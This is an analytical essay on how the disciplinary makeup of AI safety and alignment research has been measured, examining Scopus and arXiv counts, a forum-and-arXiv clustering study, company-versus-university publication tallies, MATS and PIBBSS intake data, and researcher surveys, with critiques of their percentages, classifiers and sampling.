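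Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, used these labels to describe 608 documents published between 1995 and June 2025. They searched Scopus for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. Computer science was by far the most common area, but their percentages need some care:

| Subject area | Documents | Share of all area labels | Share of the 608 documents |
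|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 455 | 40.3% | 75% |
| Engineering | 163 | 14.4% | 27% |
| Mathematics | 141 | 12.5% | 23% |
| Arts and humanities | 77 | 6.8% | 13% |
| Social sciences | 77 | 6.8% | 13% |
| Medicine | 40 | 3.5% | 7% |
| Decision sciences | 33 | 2.9% | 5% |

The percentages in the third column are those reported by Azmi and colleagues, who divided the number of documents in each area by the total number of area labels. Their 608 documents have about 1,130 labels, or nearly two each. Dividing by labels makes the percentages add up to 100, but it means that the 40.3 per cent for computer science is a share of labels. The last column divides by the number of documents instead, which gives 75 per cent for computer science.

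In their discussion, Azmi and colleagues treat shares of labels as shares of papers. They add up the first three areas and conclude that about 67 per cent of the papers are in fields such as computer science, engineering and mathematics, which can't be right because computer science alone accounts for 75 per cent. They also put the social sciences and humanities together at 13.6 per cent of publications, but the true figure is between 13 and 25 per cent, depending on how many documents have both labels. The study still supports its general conclusion that technical venues dominate, but its figure of 40 per cent for computer science is a share of labels and understates the share of papers by almost half.

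The 75 per cent covers all of computer science, and Scopus' broad areas don't separate out machine learning. The most common sources give some idea of the mixture. *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, a large series of conference proceedings, published 50 of the documents, and a series of workshop proceedings published 31. Two well-known machine-learning series, *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* (17) and *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (8), published 25 in total. *Philosophical Studies* (12), *AI and Society* (10), the journal *Philosophies* (5) and the book *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (5) together account for 32.

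This doesn't show that philosophers write more about AI safety than machine-learning researchers do. Machine-learning papers also appear in the general computing series, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 2,328 safety papers at three machine-learning conferences, far more than the 25 papers here. The search terms probably explain much of the gap, because philosophers are more likely to name the field in their abstracts, while machine-learning researchers may describe only a method and its results.

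The search also found documents that have little to do with AI safety. One of the 20 most cited, published in the *Journal of Energy Storage*, reviews ways to estimate the state of batteries that power aircraft. Seventeen of the 608 documents have no named author, so they can't be attributed to any author's discipline. Scopus's subject labels are broad even for relevant documents. When Scopus files a series under both computer science and mathematics, every paper in it counts toward the mathematics total, whether or not it contains any mathematics. Papers from AIES, an AI ethics conference run jointly by two computing associations, could count as computer science even when philosophers wrote them.

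### Research on forums

Scopus doesn't cover the Alignment Forum, a curated website created in 2018. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues tried to collect alignment research wherever it appeared for *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). They gathered the forum posts in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their results describe an earlier and much smaller field.

"Researching Alignment Research: Unsupervised Analysis" (2022) describes a dataset that includes 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. It also includes 1,326 posts from blogs and personal websites (479 of them from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 reports that were not on arXiv, and 23 books. The arXiv papers make up 12 per cent of these 6,062 items. The total is only a rough guide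 to the amount of research, because a newsletter summary counts as much as a book, and a paper and its summary can both be included.

Kirchner and colleagues analysed only the Alignment Forum posts and the arXiv papers. They thought this would cause little bias, because people often copied or announced blog posts and reports on the forum. Of these 2,845 items, 75 per cent came from the forum and the rest from arXiv.

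Kirchner and colleagues then grouped the items by subject. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the opening paragraphs instead. A standard algorithm sorted the lists into five clusters. They named each cluster based on who wrote most in it, then checked the names against the most common words.

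| Cluster | Subject | Items | More often published on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | How to learn what people want and stop AI systems from acting against it | 670 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error | 567 | arXiv |
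| AI governance | The politics, economics and ethics of the move to advanced AI | 383 | Alignment Forum |

The clusters contain 3,201 items, 356 more than the two sources supplied, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also admit that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective. Abstracts and the openings of forum posts differ in style as well as subject, so the algorithm may have partly separated the two kinds of writing. The cluster sizes therefore give only rough proportions.

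The three clusters that appeared more often on the forum hold 64 per cent of the items. A study that left out the forum would lose much of the work on foundations, values and governance but keep most of the work on language models and on agents trained by trial and error. Alignment research would then look more like machine learning than it was. Counting papers by arXiv category would add to this effect, because most of the remaining governance and ethics papers are filed under computer science.

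Including the forum has a different drawback. Kirchner and colleagues found that the items differ greatly in form and quality, and a short post by one person counts as much as a paper with more than 60 authors. In the foundations cluster, the five most prolific authors have 444 posts and papers to their names, equal to 45 per cent of the cluster, and Stuart Armstrong alone has 154. Items with two of these authors count twice in the 444, so the true share could be lower. In the tool alignment cluster, the top five account for at most 13 per cent. A count of forum posts by discipline would therefore depend heavily on the backgrounds of a few people, and a count of authors could give a very different result.

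The posts would also be hard to assign to a discipline. Work on the foundations of alignment could come from a mathematician, a philosopher or a programmer who trained in neither subject. The forum doesn't belong to any one discipline, so a study would have to classify posts by their authors or references instead of by venue.

### The classifier that reversed the balance

Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the number of arXiv papers in their collection fell sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising. They suspected that they had missed many later papers, because their list started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and they had added newer papers by hand.

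To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier, a program that scores each paper on how likely it is to be about alignment. They trained it on 80 per cent of their 707 alignment papers and 80 per cent of 1,679 other AI papers that the alignment papers cited, then tested it on the rest. Its area under the curve was 0.75, which means it would score a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen other paper about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

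They then ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's cs.AI category and kept those that scored above 75 per cent, a threshold they chose by looking at the scores of forum posts and at individual papers. This added 4,621 papers to their dataset, more than six times the number they had started with.

Before these additions, the forum supplied 75 per cent of the items from the two sources; afterwards, arXiv supplied about 70 per cent. So the study can support the claim that most alignment research appeared on a forum or that most of it appeared on arXiv, depending on whether the reader trusts the classifier.

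Kirchner and colleagues call the classifier's performance good, but a score of 0.75 allows many mistakes, and they don't report how many of the 4,621 papers really were about alignment. The classifier had learned to tell alignment papers from the papers they cite, and then had to judge a whole category that also includes expert systems, planning and automated theorem proving. It rejected nearly all of 1,000 papers on quantum physics, but that is a much easier test. Still, the original 707 papers were almost certainly too few, so the arXiv share was probably higher than 25 per cent, even if 70 is too high.

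The classifier searched only cs.AI, so its results can't show how alignment papers were spread across arXiv's categories. Kirchner and colleagues justify this by saying that most alignment papers on arXiv are in cs.AI, but they give no count and don't say whether that includes cross-lists. A search of cs.AI could miss their own study, because its primary category is cs.CY (Computers and Society). A better test would start with a hand-picked list of alignment papers from all categories and record each one's primary category and cross-lists separately. Looking up the authors' departments for a sample of the cs.CY papers would then give some idea of how many philosophers and lawyers publish under a computer-science label.

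## Who the authors are: employers, departments and training

An author usually has an employer and a highest degree in some field, and sometimes a department. Studies often use one of these facts to guess another, but an author's department doesn't establish what they trained in, and such guesses are hard to make for alignment researchers.

Suppose an AI company hires a woman with a doctorate in physics as a machine-learning engineer, and her papers list only the company as her affiliation. A study that counts company authors as computer scientists will describe her current work fairly well, since she trains language models, but not her education. If the study classifies authors by degree instead, it will count her as a physicist, even if she hasn't done any physics for ten years.

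Her colleague has a doctorate in philosophy and writes about how a language model should respond when people disagree about morals. His papers list the same affiliation as hers. If he moved to a university, he might join a philosophy department, or a computer science department that wanted someone to teach ethics. If he joined the computer science department, a count by department would classify him as a computer scientist, although his training and research had not changed.

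A study that needs an affiliation for every author will miss some independent researchers, who have no employer or department to count. Independent work is common early in an alignment career. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, surveyed its former participants in 2024, and 29 per cent of the 72 who replied were doing alignment research independently (*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*). *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that the figure was 33 per cent in December 2024 among those who had stayed on for an extension of the programme. The share among all alignment authors is probably lower, because many of these people had only recently entered the field.

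Other authors have more than one affiliation. For example, MATS employs a research manager in London who is also an affiliated lecturer at the University of Cambridge. A study could count her under the university, under MATS, or half under each.

### Companies and universities in Strauss and colleagues' count

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares safety research by employer, covering five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

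They collected 9,439 papers, most of them from OpenAlex, an open database of research publications. They searched for work published between January 2020 and March 2025 that had an author at one of the eleven institutions and used a term such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "foundation model" in its title or abstract. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and counted all of it as generative AI research. They did not do the same for Meta, so they probably underestimate its output.

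They then picked out the safety papers in two steps. First they kept any paper whose title or abstract contained any of 23 terms, including "safety", "alignment", "bias", "control", "testing" and "evaluation". These words are so common in AI research that about half of the papers passed. A language model then judged whether each remaining paper was about safety and reliability, which left 1,178. Strauss and colleagues are inconsistent about which OpenAI model did this and, unlike ETO, they don't report how often it was wrong.

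Finally, a language model put each safety paper into exactly one of eight categories, using only the title and abstract:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Measuring what models can do, and finding their risks and flaws |
| Alignment | Making systems act in line with human values and intentions, including work on deception and power-seeking |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Effects of products in use, such as addiction, persuasion and misuse for profit |
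| Ethics and bias | Unfair treatment of groups of people, and ethical decision-making |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Problems with systems that act on their own or with one another |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models reach their outputs |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and the running of institutions |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on models, theft, and leaks of personal data |

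Like the groups in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, these categories are topics rather than disciplines. The model's sorting was also rough. Strauss and colleagues define post-deployment risks to include sycophancy, but the model put several papers on it under alignment or elsewhere, so they had to list the papers on this kind of behaviour separately.

Papers in computer science often have many authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author with several affiliations to just one, choosing one of the eleven institutions in their study whenever they could. Someone who works at both Stanford and a small non-profit therefore counts entirely as Stanford. Splitting the credit reduces the universities' safety papers from 795 to 438 and the companies'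 from 383 to 255. The companies keep a larger share of their total, which suggests they write a larger part of their papers without outside help.

It is easy to misread the table that reports these adjusted figures. Below the 438 and 255 safety papers is a row labelled "All Generative AI", with 3,140 papers for universities and 1,272 for companies. Dividing the first row by the second would make safety 14 per cent of university research and 20 per cent of company research. But the second row evidently leaves out the safety papers. The two rows add up to 3,578 and 1,527, which are exactly the totals that Strauss and colleagues give elsewhere for all generative-AI research. The unadjusted rows also add up to exactly 9,439. The shares should therefore be lower:

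| Papers, adjusted for authorship | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 438 | 255 |
| Other generative AI | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety as a share of all | 12% | 17% |

Strauss and colleagues give nearly the same shares in a footnote, 12 and 16 per cent.

Even the difference between 12 and 17 per cent may partly come from the keyword search. Electrical engineers also write about transformers, the devices that change the voltage in a power grid. The search could have included their papers in the universities' total, and the language model would then have classified them as not about safety, which would lower the universities' safety share. Nobody has reported how many such papers there are, and the effect may be small.

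Companies wrote 37 per cent of the adjusted safety papers in this collection and universities wrote 63 per cent. This split is by sector and does not show the authors' disciplines. Strauss and colleagues identified universities by a code for the whole institution, so a Stanford law professor counts the same as a Stanford computer scientist. Likewise, a psychologist at Anthropic counts the same as an engineer there.

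The choice of institutions also limits what the split can show about sectors. Strauss and colleagues chose the eleven for their contributions to AI research, so the 63 per cent covers only six universities, and a wider list would probably raise it. The list includes no non-profit research institutes. An independent researcher's paper can enter the collection only if a co-author works at one of the eleven, and even then the independent researcher's share of the credit isn't counted.

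Either companies or universities can appear to dominate, depending on whether a study counts papers or citations. Across all generative AI research, companies wrote 30 per cent of the adjusted papers but received 60 per cent of the citations. Google DeepMind alone had 69,453 citations, more than the four most cited universities combined. But citation totals can depend heavily on a few papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data left out OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total from 17,709 to more than 30,000.

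The companies' most influential work was on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while ethics and bias were much more prominent in university research. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to a school of thought concerned with existential risk. Another possible explanation is that companies hire mostly engineers, who choose problems they know how to solve. Data on employers can't distinguish between these explanations, because they would all produce the same pattern.

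### What training programmes report

Programmes that prepare people for alignment research collect application forms and CVs, so they should know what their participants studied. Few have published it.

PIBBSS, a fellowship that pairs researchers from the natural and social sciences with alignment mentors, admitted 20 fellows in 2022. About five had a background in philosophy, four in complex systems or physics, four in neuroscience or cognitive science, three in biology and one in chemistry, with computational social science among the remaining fields. These numbers are approximate, and a background isn't necessarily a degree. Because PIBBSS set out to recruit people who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, the fact that a quarter of its fellows were philosophers reflects its recruiting and doesn't show that a quarter of alignment researchers are philosophers.

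MATS is larger and has published more, but its figures cover the level of people's degrees, not their field. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes the 63 people MATS admitted that winter, and *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* describes the 60 it admitted the summer before. The figures for applicants come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), one of a set of unsigned analyses of MATS's application data.

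| Group | Number of people | What is known about their degrees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, summer 2023 | 60 | 13% had a doctorate and 10% were studying for one | *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* |
| Admitted, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 28% had a doctorate or were studying for one | Rocket and colleagues |
| Former participants who answered a survey in 2024 | 72 | 20% had a doctorate | *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* |
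| Applicants, sixth cohort | 1,184 | 20% at doctoral level | *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* |
| Applicants, ninth cohort | 1,296 | 28% at doctoral level | *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* |
| Applicants, summer 2026 | 2,210 | 8% at doctoral level | *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* |

The fall to 8 per cent in 2026 is probably not real. The percentages for that cohort add up to only 75, so a quarter of the applicants are missing from the breakdown, and many of them could be doctoral students. According to the accompanying text, the share of applicants at bachelor's level has also grown, but the table shows a fall from 44 to 35 per cent.

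None of these figures would distinguish a doctorate in physics from one in law. *Applying to MATS* says, without giving numbers, that many successful participants come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies, and that machine learning experience is helpful but not required. SPAR, a part-time programme with similar mentoring, and AI Safety Camp, which organises participants into research teams, don't appear to have published their participants' degree fields either.

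### Why an intake is not a sample of the field

Even a full list of participants' degrees would describe only the people a programme chose. In winter 2023–24, MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate had done technical research at postgraduate level in a field such as computer science, machine learning, mathematics or physics. It also encouraged people without that background to apply, but the description will have deterred some philosophers and psychologists.

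*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, another of the unsigned analyses, gives the formula that MATS used in 2026 to score applicants for its empirical track, which covers experimental research on AI systems:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical score was 50 per cent machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent software engineering and 20 per cent mathematics, which made them 17.5, 10.5 and 7 per cent of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with perfect marks but distant research experience would get 80 out of 100. About 2,200 people applied to MATS that year, about 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers, so losing 20 points could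 easily decide the result.

The formula may be a sensible way to choose people for experiments on language models, and MATS had separate tracks for policy and theory. But if the people in the empirical track were mostly computer scientists, the formula would be part of the reason.

Mentors' interests also affect who is admitted. *MATS Mentor Selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose the mentors, who then choose the participants. In winter 2023–24, 52 per cent of participants' presentations were about interpretability, and Rocket and colleagues planned to reduce that share.

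A change like that could alter the mix of degrees. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares how different groups of mentors ranked applicants in 2026. Among applicants with otherwise equal scores, those one standard deviation better at mathematics had about three times the odds of a place on an interpretability mentor's list. For mentors who study dangerous capabilities, mathematics made almost no difference. So if MATS replaced some interpretability mentors with mentors from other areas, it might admit fewer mathematicians, even if mathematicians were as interested in alignment as before. However, the interpretability result is based on only 41 successful applicants. The analysis also contradicts itself about mentors who work on controlling AI systems. Its text reports that mathematics counted strongly against applicants, but its table shows a small effect in their favour.

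MATS also uses programming tests to select participants. In winter 2023–24, 40 per cent of the people it accepted had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15 per cent of applicants. Mentors had enough tests for only 20 to 32 per cent of their applicants, so the comparison excludes most applicants. According to the 2026 overview of the MATS analyses, test scores predicted who was accepted across three cohorts but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated participants' work.

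The test scores are only weak evidence that programming ability doesn't matter for alignment research. MATS had already turned away nearly everyone with a low score, and a test can't show much about differences in performance among people who all did well on it. Because MATS selected for programming, a cohort full of good programmers is also poor evidence that the research needs them. MATS also advises future applicants to improve their machine learning and software engineering, so some people may acquire those skills to get in, whatever their degree.

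MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to figures in the discussion of *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. A difference in degree fields between those two cohorts could come from a change in who applied, stricter selection, or both. Readers could separate these causes only if MATS published the degree fields of applicants and admitted participants for each track and year.

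### How to measure authors' training directly

No published study appears to have recorded the degree fields of a defined set of alignment authors. Doing so would be tedious but not technically difficult. *Analysis of Insight Data Science Fellows* (2018) did something similar for Insight, a programme that helped people with doctorates move into data science. Its author collected the public profiles of 794 fellows and identified the academic background of all but 68. But Insight advertised having more than 1,400 fellows, so the analysis covered at most about half.

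To study the degrees held by alignment authors, a researcher would first need a list of papers and posts chosen without regard to discipline, including those on arXiv and the Alignment Forum. The researcher could draw a random sample of several hundred items, list all their authors, and look up each author's degrees in CVs, personal websites and university thesis collections. Two people should classify the degrees separately and report how often they agree.

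The rules for classifying difficult cases, such as people partway through a degree, would affect the results considerably. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 28 per cent had a doctorate or were studying for one, but only 10 per cent had finished. A student with a bachelor's degree in physics who is halfway through a doctorate in computer science is a physicist by highest completed degree and a computer scientist by current degree, so the study should record both.

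Degree titles are also a poor guide to who trained in machine learning. Most people who specialise in it receive a degree in computer science, statistics or engineering, and a doctorate in computer science could equally be about databases. To find out how many authors trained in it, a researcher would have to read their thesis titles, and perhaps the abstracts.

Some authors will be impossible to trace. Forum users can publish under a pseudonym, as the first author did on MATS's own winter retrospective. People without a university post are less likely to have a CV online, and their degrees may well differ from everyone else's. The study should therefore show how much the missing people could change the result. Suppose it traces 400 of 500 authors and finds that 280 of them, or 70 per cent, have computing degrees. The true share could be anywhere from 56 per cent, if none of the missing 100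 had one, to 76 per cent, if all of them did. That range is much wider than the normal sampling error for a random sample of 400, which is about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points.

The researcher would also have to decide whether to count each person once or weight people by how much they wrote, since a few people wrote much of the forum's work on the foundations of alignment. Both results are worth reporting, because a discipline could supply few of the authors but a large part of the work.

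The same study could record each author's employer and department, which would take little extra time. If 95 per cent of company authors had computing degrees, later researchers could reasonably use employer as a rough guide to training, but if only 60 per cent did, they would have to keep looking up CVs.

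## What researchers say about their own fields

A CV lists what someone studied, but researchers have to be asked which field they now consider their own and what research they wanted to do but gave up. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about a supervisor who wants only to improve benchmark scores and build artificial general intelligence. The student is interested in sociotechnical questions, which concern technology together with the people and institutions around it, and plans to work them into the doctorate while making it look, on the surface, like AI research. If the plan succeeds, a count of theses will include the student's as AI research, and a count by department will probably include the student as a computer scientist.

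Surveys can also reach people who write few papers. Bo and colleagues accepted anyone who said they worked on AI safety or ethics, including independent researchers and policy staff who may never publish. But a survey covers only the people its organisers managed to find and persuade to take part, and there is no register of alignment researchers from which to draw a random sample.

### Where the respondents come from

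A survey's sampling frame is the list or channel from which its organisers draw respondents. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 AI experts, most by personal email, to take the survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop recruited about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) by posting on the forum LessWrong. Bo and colleagues relied mainly on the attendance list of a 2026 conference.

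| Survey | Sampling frame | Answers | Closest question to discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Three conferences, a Greek AI association and 100 highly cited AI authors | 170 | "Main home academic discipline", with eight options |
| Berg and colleagues | Readers of LessWrong | About 125 | Whether alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or something similar |
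| Bo and colleagues | Mostly people who attended a conference on safe and ethical AI | 93 | Main area of AI research, with four options |

Surveys of what sounds like the same population can give opposite answers if they use different sampling frames, so relying on one survey can mislead readers about how settled a question is. The company that ran the 2024 survey also surveyed about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and again recruited on forums. These respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. A reader commenting on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covers both groups, cited a much larger survey of the movement. That survey included more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations and 800 who worked directly on a cause, and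 both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority.

### The 93 respondents of 2026

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17 who volunteered for a follow-up to learn what safety and ethics researchers think of research on human subjects, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. They did not set out to measure how large each part of the field is.

The survey team recruited mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI (IASEAI), which brings together people from universities, companies, non-profits and governments. From the association's database, they chose attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior position. They also advertised on their social media and searched Google Scholar for authors of influential papers, giving priority to under-represented areas when needed. For example, they wrote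 to recent authors in the journal *Minds and Machines* to find philosophers. They don't report how many people they invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate.

Each respondent chose the area that their work "primarily aligns with" from four options, which came with examples:

| Main area | Examples in the questionnaire | Respondents | Share | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model training and evaluation, AI safety/alignment, interpretability, proofs | 32 | 34% | 6 |
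| Sociotechnical | Psychology, human–computer interaction, science and technology studies, empirical work on ethics and fairness, social science | 26 | 28% | 5 |
| Governance | Policy, law, economics | 25 | 27% | 4 |
| Normative | Philosophy, ethical theory, conceptual work | 10 | 11% | 2 |

Bo and colleagues call these four areas disciplines, but a lawyer and an economist would both tick "governance". The technical option is a bigger problem for studying alignment, because it lists "AI safety/alignment" as an example. A philosopher who writes about which values an AI system should have could reasonably tick "normative" because of the method or "technical" because that option names the subject. The questionnaire therefore partly builds in the assumption that alignment is technical work, so the answers are not suitable for testing that assumption.

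When Bo and colleagues asked about a second area, 77 of the 93 respondents (83 per cent) named one. The share who named technical work either first or second is almost certainly well above 34 per cent. Most of these people may work across fields, or the categories may just be so broad that most projects touch two of them.

Bo and colleagues also asked respondents to write in their "specific discipline", but they don't report the answers. Their examples were model evaluation, critical computing and policy, which are closer to topics than to academic departments, so some people probably wrote down what they were working on. The education question recorded the level of a person's degree but not its subject. We know that 41 respondents had a doctorate and 22 were studying for one, but not how many of those doctorates were in computer science.

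### What 32 out of 93 can support

It is tempting to conclude that about a third of safety and ethics researchers are technical, and to attach a margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one for a percentage, and it works better than the simpler textbook formula when the sample is small. If p is the share in the sample, n is the number of respondents and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is

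[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 32 out of 93, this gives 35.0 per cent, plus or minus 9.5 points, or roughly 25 to 45 per cent.

The calculation correctly describes how much the result would vary by chance if Bo and colleagues had drawn 93 people at random from the whole field, but they did not do this or claim to. They looked for people from areas that were short of respondents. This is sensible when the aim is to compare areas, but it means that the sizes of the four groups partly reflect how hard the recruiters worked to fill each one.

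Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 700 are technical, 120 sociotechnical, 120 in governance and 60 normative. Bo and colleagues would have got the sample they did if they had reached about 5 per cent of the technical researchers, 22 per cent of the sociotechnical ones, 21 per cent of those in governance and 17 per cent of the normative ones. Those rates are plausible for a conference on safe and ethical AI, with extra recruiting among philosophers. The true technical share would then be 70 per cent, far outside the interval. A larger survey that recruited people in the same way wouldn't fix this, because with 930 respondents and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 31 and 38 per cent and still exclude the true share.

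Even the direction of the error is unclear. IASEAI probably attracts more lawyers and social scientists than a machine-learning conference does. But Bo and colleagues chose it partly because it has more technical safety researchers than the main AI ethics conferences, and one interviewee thought safety groups had the money and the presence there.

The sample is also heavily academic. Sixty-six respondents worked or studied at universities, 18 worked at non-profits, seven in industry and two in government. Only one interviewee worked at a company. Bo and colleagues say industry researchers are under-represented relative to their influence. If company researchers are mostly technical, the survey understates the technical share.

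Pollsters often correct for a shortage like this by giving extra weight to the underrepresented group. That would require knowing how many safety and ethics researchers work in industry, which nobody does. Seven people are also too few to represent all of them. If five of the seven were technical, the Wilson interval for the technical share of industry researchers would run from 36 to 92 per cent, even if the seven were a random sample.

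### How technical researchers differed from the others

The comparisons between areas are the more useful part of the survey because they don't depend on the groups being the right size. They still depend on the people in each group being reasonably typical of it.

Bo and colleagues described four risks to their respondents: that programmers who rely on AI will lose their skills, that languages will die out because AI works best in English, that AI tools will make biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, and that misaligned AI will cause human extinction. Respondents rated how useful several methods would be for studying each risk, on a five-point scale. The methods included some that involved people, such as testing a company's employees over time to see whether their programming got worse, and some that didn't, such as running a benchmark on the AI system.

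Bo and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the difference between each person's ratings of the human and non-human methods. Sociotechnical researchers rated the human methods 0.74 points higher. The difference was 0.32 points smaller for technical researchers (β = −0.32, p = 0.017, implying a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.58 to −0.06). It was also 0.38 points smaller when the risk was low and 0.33 points smaller when the harm lay in the future.

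Adding these coefficients together, with a serious and present risk as the baseline, gives the model's estimate for each kind of scenario:

| Scenario | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (high risk, present) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction (high risk, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills (low risk, present) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Loss of languages (low risk, future) | 0.03 | −0.29 |

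Technical researchers preferred research on people to computational methods for studying biased decisions. They were close to neutral on extinction and programming skills, and preferred computational methods only for the loss of languages.

Bo and colleagues say that technical researchers "undervalue" human methods, but the ratings can't show whose judgement is better. The comparison group was also bound to favour human methods, because the survey's sociotechnical option named psychology, human–computer interaction and social science, fields that normally study people. Governance researchers had a difference of −0.24, not much smaller than that of technical researchers, although it was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). The survey therefore gives better evidence that sociotechnical researchers rate human methods unusually highly than that technical researchers rate them unusually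 low.

Technical researchers also reported less collaboration with people in other areas than sociotechnical and governance researchers did (p = 0.001 for each difference, after correcting for multiple comparisons). Bo and colleagues state that technical researchers collaborate less than all the others, but they tested this against only two of the three other groups, leaving out the ten normative researchers because there were so few.

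Group size alone could explain this result. Suppose a field has 80 technical researchers and 20 others, and 40 collaborations that each link one technical researcher with one of the others. The technical researchers average half a collaboration each with the other group, while the others average two. The technical group looks four times more insular only because it is four times larger. Bo and colleagues may well be right that technical researchers keep to themselves more, but distinguishing a preference from the effect of group size would require records of who writes papers with whom and the size of each group.

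Respondents' ratings of obstacles help explain why so little safety research involves human subjects. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, with no significant differences between areas. Uncertainty about how to do such research did differ between areas, averaging 0.87 among sociotechnical researchers and 1.9 among both technical and governance researchers.

Cost also affects how many papers a discipline produces. One interviewee said computational work cost under $1,000 a paper. Another had planned to study how people interact with AI using neuroscience methods, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but had to abandon the study after losing a grant. Two interviews can't establish that these figures are typical, but if they are, the money for that study would have paid for at least 300 computational papers. Counting papers gives a large advantage to disciplines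 that can produce them cheaply, and it leaves out studies that were abandoned for lack of funding.

The interviews also give some evidence that some researchers choose their methods partly by what the people around them will accept, a form of control that doesn't show up in their publications or in author counts. One interviewee's mentors opposed working with human subjects. Two others said their institutions or leaders didn't see the value of empirical methods. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided human studies because she expected her colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research.

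But 17 volunteers can't show how common this is. Most interviewees had some experience of research on people, and those who agreed to talk about it were probably more enthusiastic than average. Bo and colleagues argue that the shortage of sceptics in their study means the real differences between areas are larger than they measured. That follows only if the missing sceptics are mostly from technical fields. If sceptical lawyers and philosophers also stayed away, the differences could be the same size or smaller.

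### A forum survey from 2024

Berg and colleagues surveyed alignment researchers specifically, so their survey is closer to the subject in one way. But it dates from early 2024, and the field has grown so much since then that the results are best treated as a record of the field at that time.

AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and recruited almost all of them through LessWrong. Its invitation post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, promised a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation for each researcher who completed the form. A reader asked who counted as an alignment researcher, and whether someone who had only taken an introductory course would qualify. AE Studio replied that the form would ask about such things and encouraged anyone "associated with alignment" to take part.

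Berg and colleagues nevertheless describe the survey as one of *technical* alignment researchers. If the word "technical" led philosophers or lawyers to skip the survey, the sample would lean towards computer science. If they took part anyway, the label would be wrong. Either way, the results can't show how technical the field was.

More than 55 per cent of the respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. They had expected less enthusiasm from their colleagues. The result suggests that many of them thought something was missing, but it doesn't show how narrow the field was, since people in a field that is already mixed can still want more variety.

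The survey also included a question about whether alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or a similar subject. Berg and colleagues don't give the overall split, but they report that women were slightly less likely than men to think such a background necessary, and more likely to want a multidisciplinary field. Men made up 84 per cent of the sample and outnumbered women by about nine to one, so the comparison rests on roughly a dozen women, and a few different respondents could have removed or reversed the gap.

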